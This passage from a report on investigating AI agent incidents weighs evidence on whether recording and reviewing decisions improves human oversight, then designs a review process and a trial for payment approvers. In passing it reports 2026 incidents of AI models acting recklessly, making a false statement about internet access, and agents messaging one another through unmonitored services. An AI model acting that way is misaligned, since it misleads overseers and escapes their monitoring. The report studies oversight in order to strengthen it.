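A company can withhold a lot even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the pace of research and not the incidents, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated reason was to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

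All these arrangements also depend on the company's consent. By contrast, the NTSB can investigate an airline without being invited, and the airline cannot end an investigation that is going badly for it.

### What investigators need from the logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs in order to find the cause of an agent's failure. It distinguishes three kinds of cause: problems with the system itself, such as its training; problems in the context, such as a web page containing hidden instructions; and cognitive errors by the agent, such as misunderstanding a request. Anthropic's incidents probably involved all three: training that left the models reckless, a false statement about internet access, and a biased reading of the evidence.

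Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and organisations that use agents keep three types of information and give it to investigators on request. The 2026 investigations show how each type is useful.

| Information | What it made possible | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including prompts, reasoning and actions | Anthropic could find the point at which Mythos 5 considered real-world harm | OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so investigators had to estimate them |
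| Documents about the system, and access to it | Anthropic could re-run its models with altered evidence | OpenAI had deactivated the main model in its incident, so METR could not test it |
| Details of the tools the agent used | Artifactory's files revealed the agents' messages to one another | Agents also communicated through other services, which those files did not cover |

In the middle row's case, OpenAI had good security reasons to shut the model down, but without the model nobody could repeat the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's diagnosis. A company that withdraws a dangerous model should keep a secure copy that investigators can use under supervision.

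This list mainly covers the agent, so it would not be enough for judging the people overseeing it. For the decision of 27 June, an investigator would also need records of the alert as the on-call staff saw it, what they knew about the message board, who had authority to stop the test, and whether anybody told that person. These would come from alert systems, staff chats and interviews.

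## Does keeping and reviewing records improve later oversight?

Anthropic tightened its monitoring after the 2026 incidents, but it has not shown that its staff now notice problems sooner. No published study appears to have tested whether reviewing an AI system's logs makes people better at overseeing it. The closest evidence comes from studies of police officers, drivers, doctors and people who work with simpler automation.

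Records might improve later performance because people take more care when they know somebody could check on them, or because they learn from feedback on what they did. In the accounts department, the company could tell the employee that it saves every approval screen, or a supervisor could go through five of those screens with them. Saving screens costs little, but going through them takes up the supervisor's time, so a company needs to know whether the feedback helps enough to justify that time.

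### Being recorded

Police body cameras provide the largest test of recording without added feedback. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them, then compared the two groups over about seven months. The officers assigned cameras used them, uploading an average of 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 in the other group.

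The main analysis covered 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts. Those with cameras reported an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87. The 95% interval runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more, so the cameras may have made no difference. Public complaints were higher by 57 per 1,000 officers, which could also be chance. The trial found no clear effect on arrests or court outcomes either.

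Several things could have hidden an effect of the cameras. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so a camera might have influenced an officer who wasn't wearing one. But force and complaints did not change in either group after the cameras arrived, which counts against this. Bystanders' phones might already have improved officers' behaviour, but the cameras made no difference to the use of force at night, when fewer people are filming. Officers also reported their own use of force, and cameras may have led them to report incidents they would once have left out. Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that this hid a large effect.

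The trial tested wearing a camera, not regular coaching based on the footage. Footage can also be valuable evidence even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Still, a company should not assume that its staff will check payments more carefully just because it keeps a record of their screens.

### Coaching drivers from video

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, studied feedback in 315 vehicles at two US companies, one delivering goods and the other servicing oil and gas sites. Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. A sudden manoeuvre triggered a 30-second recording, and trained observers scored one randomly chosen recording per vehicle per day for risky behaviour such as texting or running a stop sign.

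At some sites, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. In another period, drivers had the light and a supervisor also coached them privately, using clips of their own driving. The order of the two periods varied between sites. Drivers at the control sites received neither form of feedback, but the cameras recorded them throughout. The study therefore measured the effect of feedback on people who were already being recorded.

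The table shows the share of scored clips that contained seriously risky driving.

| Period | Sites with feedback | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only (sites that had not yet had coaching) | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The control figure of 9.8% covers both feedback periods. The odds of risky driving fell significantly more with coaching plus lights than at the control sites, with an odds ratio of 0.52, where 1 would mean no difference. The raw totals imply a smaller effect, a ratio of about 0.72, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. For lights alone the ratio was 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.43, so they may not have helped at all. The lights reacted only to harsh manoeuvres, whereas a supervisor watching the video could warn a driver about holding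 a phone.

The control drivers improved too, from 12.6% to 9.8%, although the only feedback they received was a weekly chart of their whole site's performance. If the companies had coached everyone and compared the figures before and after coaching, they would probably have overestimated its effect.

The benefit lasted after the coaching ended, at least for serious risks. Coached drivers kept most of their improvement in seatbelt use, but the control drivers had also improved by the end, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

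One of the companies did not assign its sites to groups at random, and 16% of the clips were unusable because something blocked the view. The coaching sessions were private, so the researchers don't know what the supervisors said. The study also left out collisions, because the company that supplied the cameras would not score them for fear of liability. NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute that ran the study, lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often also crash more.

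In an older European trial, Wouters and Bos (2000), *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, counted 1,836 accidents among 840 vehicles, 270 of which had recorders. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The margin of error was wide, according to *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997), a summary by SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute behind the trial. Fleet owners had volunteered and paid for the recorders, so they may have been keener on safety in other ways.

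The drivers in that trial knew that managers could confront them with the data, so the trial can't separate the effect of recording from the effect of feedback. Knowing this may also explain why the recorders seemed to work when body cameras did not, but that is only a guess because the two trials differ in many other ways.

### Feedback and debriefing at work

Medicine has tested feedback far more often than any other profession. In audit and feedback, someone measures how often a doctor follows a standard, such as prescribing a recommended drug, and gives the doctor the result. This is much like telling an approver how many planted frauds they missed. The latest edition of *Audit and feedback* (2026), by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020.

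The typical benefit is small. Across 558 outcomes, the median improvement in following the standard was 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the outcomes did not improve. The average improvement was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2) in an analysis that gave more weight to larger trials. An employee who catches half of all harmful payments would stop about one more in every 20 if they improved by that much.

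Feedback tended to work better when performance was poor to begin with, when it covered the individual and not just the team, and when it came with a specific plan for improvement. Comparing people with top performers instead of the average also helped. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them. More than half of the groups receiving feedback also received some education, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

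Twenty test cases are too few to rank employees, but the company could still show each employee the payments they missed. It should not assume that more reports are better. Employees may come to treat a monthly report as routine, as they do the approvals it describes. In the Cochrane review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected.

Debriefing, where people discuss a task they have just completed and how to do it better, seems to have larger effects. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefed people scored an average of 0.67 standard deviations higher than others. At that effect size, the average debriefed person would do better than about 75% of people who had no debrief. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action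 Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies.

These figures are probably higher than an accounts department could expect. An evidence summary from Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the later meta-analysis as fairly low in quality, because it combined strong and weak study designs and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Much of the research was also done in training, where people can soon practise the same task again. An approver who sees a real fraud once every 33 mornings has little chance to practise, which is another reason to plant test cases.

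A debrief may not need a recording if the person leading it watched the work. In *Value of Debriefing during Simulated Crisis Management* (2006), Georges Savoldelli and colleagues put 42 trainee anaesthetists through simulated emergencies. Trainees who discussed their performance with an instructor improved, while those who received no debrief did not. Watching a video as well as having the discussion brought no clear further benefit, but the instructor had just seen the trainee at work. A supervisor who wants to discuss a payment from three weeks ago wasn't there and would have nothing to go on without a record. Keiser reviewed 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology has largely been a side issue in work on debriefing, so research offers little guidance on how to use such a record.

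### Having to explain a decision

People may also check an automated system more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a flight task and an automated aid like those in their 1999 experiment. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Being accountable for other things, such as response times, did not have the same benefit. An employee whose manager asks only whether the queue was clear by 10:30 may therefore not check the system more carefully.

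*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) found a similar benefit among 52 students doing a simulated combat task. The students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but making them accountable removed this difference.

The results for airline pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more inclined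 to feel responsible. Telling pilots they were accountable may have added little because professionals already expect to answer for their work.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the decision, not just in how it turned out. People tend to defend a decision they have already committed to, and to tell their boss what they know the boss wants to hear.

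For the supplier payment, a supervisor who asks "What did you check before approving this?" is judging the process, while one who asks "Why did you pay a fraudster?" is judging the outcome. Fraud is so rare that an employee who checks nothing will usually avoid the second question, so the supervisor should also ask what was checked for some payments that turned out to be fine. The company still needs to look at outcomes, because staff could follow a bad procedure perfectly and still pay fraudsters, but outcomes are better suited to judging the procedure than the person who followed it.

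### A monthly review

The accounts department could use these findings in a monthly review. The review would start with the results of the planted tests, any payments that led to complaints, and a random sample of payments, including some that the harness released without requesting approval. The tests provide the miss rate, and the random sample can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

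Somebody from outside the team would then use the saved screens and a conversation with the employee to work out why the employee missed each intervention, which would suggest what to change. The conversation should not feed into disciplinary cases, because people are more likely to speak openly if they won't be punished for what they say. Aviation protects its confidential reports for the same reason.

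| Why nobody stopped the payment | Evidence | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The harness never asked | A standing rule released the money | The agent's permissions |
| The screen left out the warning sign | The saved screen has no notice of the new account | The approval screen |
| The employee did not notice the warning | The notice was visible, but the window closed after two seconds | The number of approvals, or the design of the notice |
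| The employee noticed but misjudged it | They opened the supplier file and thought the change looked normal | Training, using this case |
| The employee had doubts but no time or authority to act | A note or message asking for help | The deadline, or who may hold a payment |

Training is often the easiest response, but it does not fix every kind of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, includes an experiment in which training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, but did not stop them from missing problems that the aid had not reported. If the agent's summary leaves out the change of account, improving the screen is more likely to help than training.

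Suppose ten employees together catch 100 of 200 planted frauds in one quarter. The review finds that in 70 of the 100 misses, nothing on the screen showed that the account was new, so the company adds a notice. In the next quarter, the employees catch 150 of 200 new planted frauds. That rise of 25 percentage points (95% interval about 16 to 34) is very unlikely to be luck. The company should also check how many harmless payments the employees now reject, since they could catch every fraud by rejecting every payment.

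The notice may still not explain all of the improvement. The second quarter might have been quieter, or a fraud at another company might have made everyone more careful. Companies are also most likely to make changes after an unusually bad quarter, and the next one would probably have been better anyway. The accounts department can accept this doubt if the notice took little effort. A company about to spend hundreds of hours a year on coaching would want firmer evidence, which requires a comparison group.

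### A trial that would test it

A useful trial would randomly assign teams of reviewers, not individuals, because colleagues talk to one another and share supervisors. Comparing its four groups would separate the effect of recording from that of feedback.

| Group | What the company records | What the reviewers receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only each decision and its time | Nothing |
| B | The full information record, with the reviewers' knowledge | Nothing |
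| C | The same as B | An hour a month of general training on how AI agents go wrong |
| D | The same as B | An hour a month going through their own decisions with a supervisor |

Comparing A with B would show whether being recorded makes people more careful. This comparison could miss part of the effect, because group A would also know that the company logs its decisions. The comparison between C and D matters most, because it would show whether using people's own records adds anything to ordinary training of the same length.

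The main outcome would be the share of planted harmful requests that reviewers stop. The tests could follow the 1999 flight experiment, which Skitka's report to NASA also describes. In that experiment, the aid failed to report six of 100 events and gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges in six others. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. In an accounts trial, the agent could fail to mention a new bank account in some tests and, in others, state that the supplier had confirmed the account when the saved email showed otherwise.

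The same students still did better across all 100 events than students with no aid, scoring 89 against 84. The trial should therefore also measure how reviewers handle ordinary requests, including how many harmless ones they reject and how long they take. The harness should not notify reviewers in groups A, B and C when they miss a test, because that would be feedback. They would need to know from the start that they will be tested and that the results can't affect their pay or jobs.

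Each team would take tests beforehand, then spend six months in its group. The researchers would measure the main outcome with 20 new tests per reviewer, based on frauds the coaching had not covered, and test again three months after the coaching stopped. They should publish their analysis plan in advance, as Yokum and colleagues did. They should also count every team in its assigned group, even if its supervisor skipped the coaching. In Bell's study, one site coached only 52% of the drivers who should have had a session, and some supervisors at a real company would skip sessions too.

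The trial would have to be large. Suppose reviewers without coaching catch 50% of the tests, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 56%, which is close to Cochrane's average for doctors. The usual formula for the number of tests per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.56, the formula gives about 1,080 tests per group. But it assumes that results are independent, and members of a team tend to perform alike. Researchers therefore multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per team and ρ measures how similar results are within a team. With ten reviewers per team and 20 tests per reviewer, m is 200. If ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is about 5, so each group needs 27 teams and the whole study needs 1,080 reviewers. If ρ is 0.05, each group needs 60 teams.

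Few accounts departments are big enough to run this trial, but a software company that supplies approval screens to many customers could run it across them. An AI company could probably also afford it, since Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for its experiment with dangerous commands. However, a trial using testers hired for a single session could not show whether coaching still works months later.
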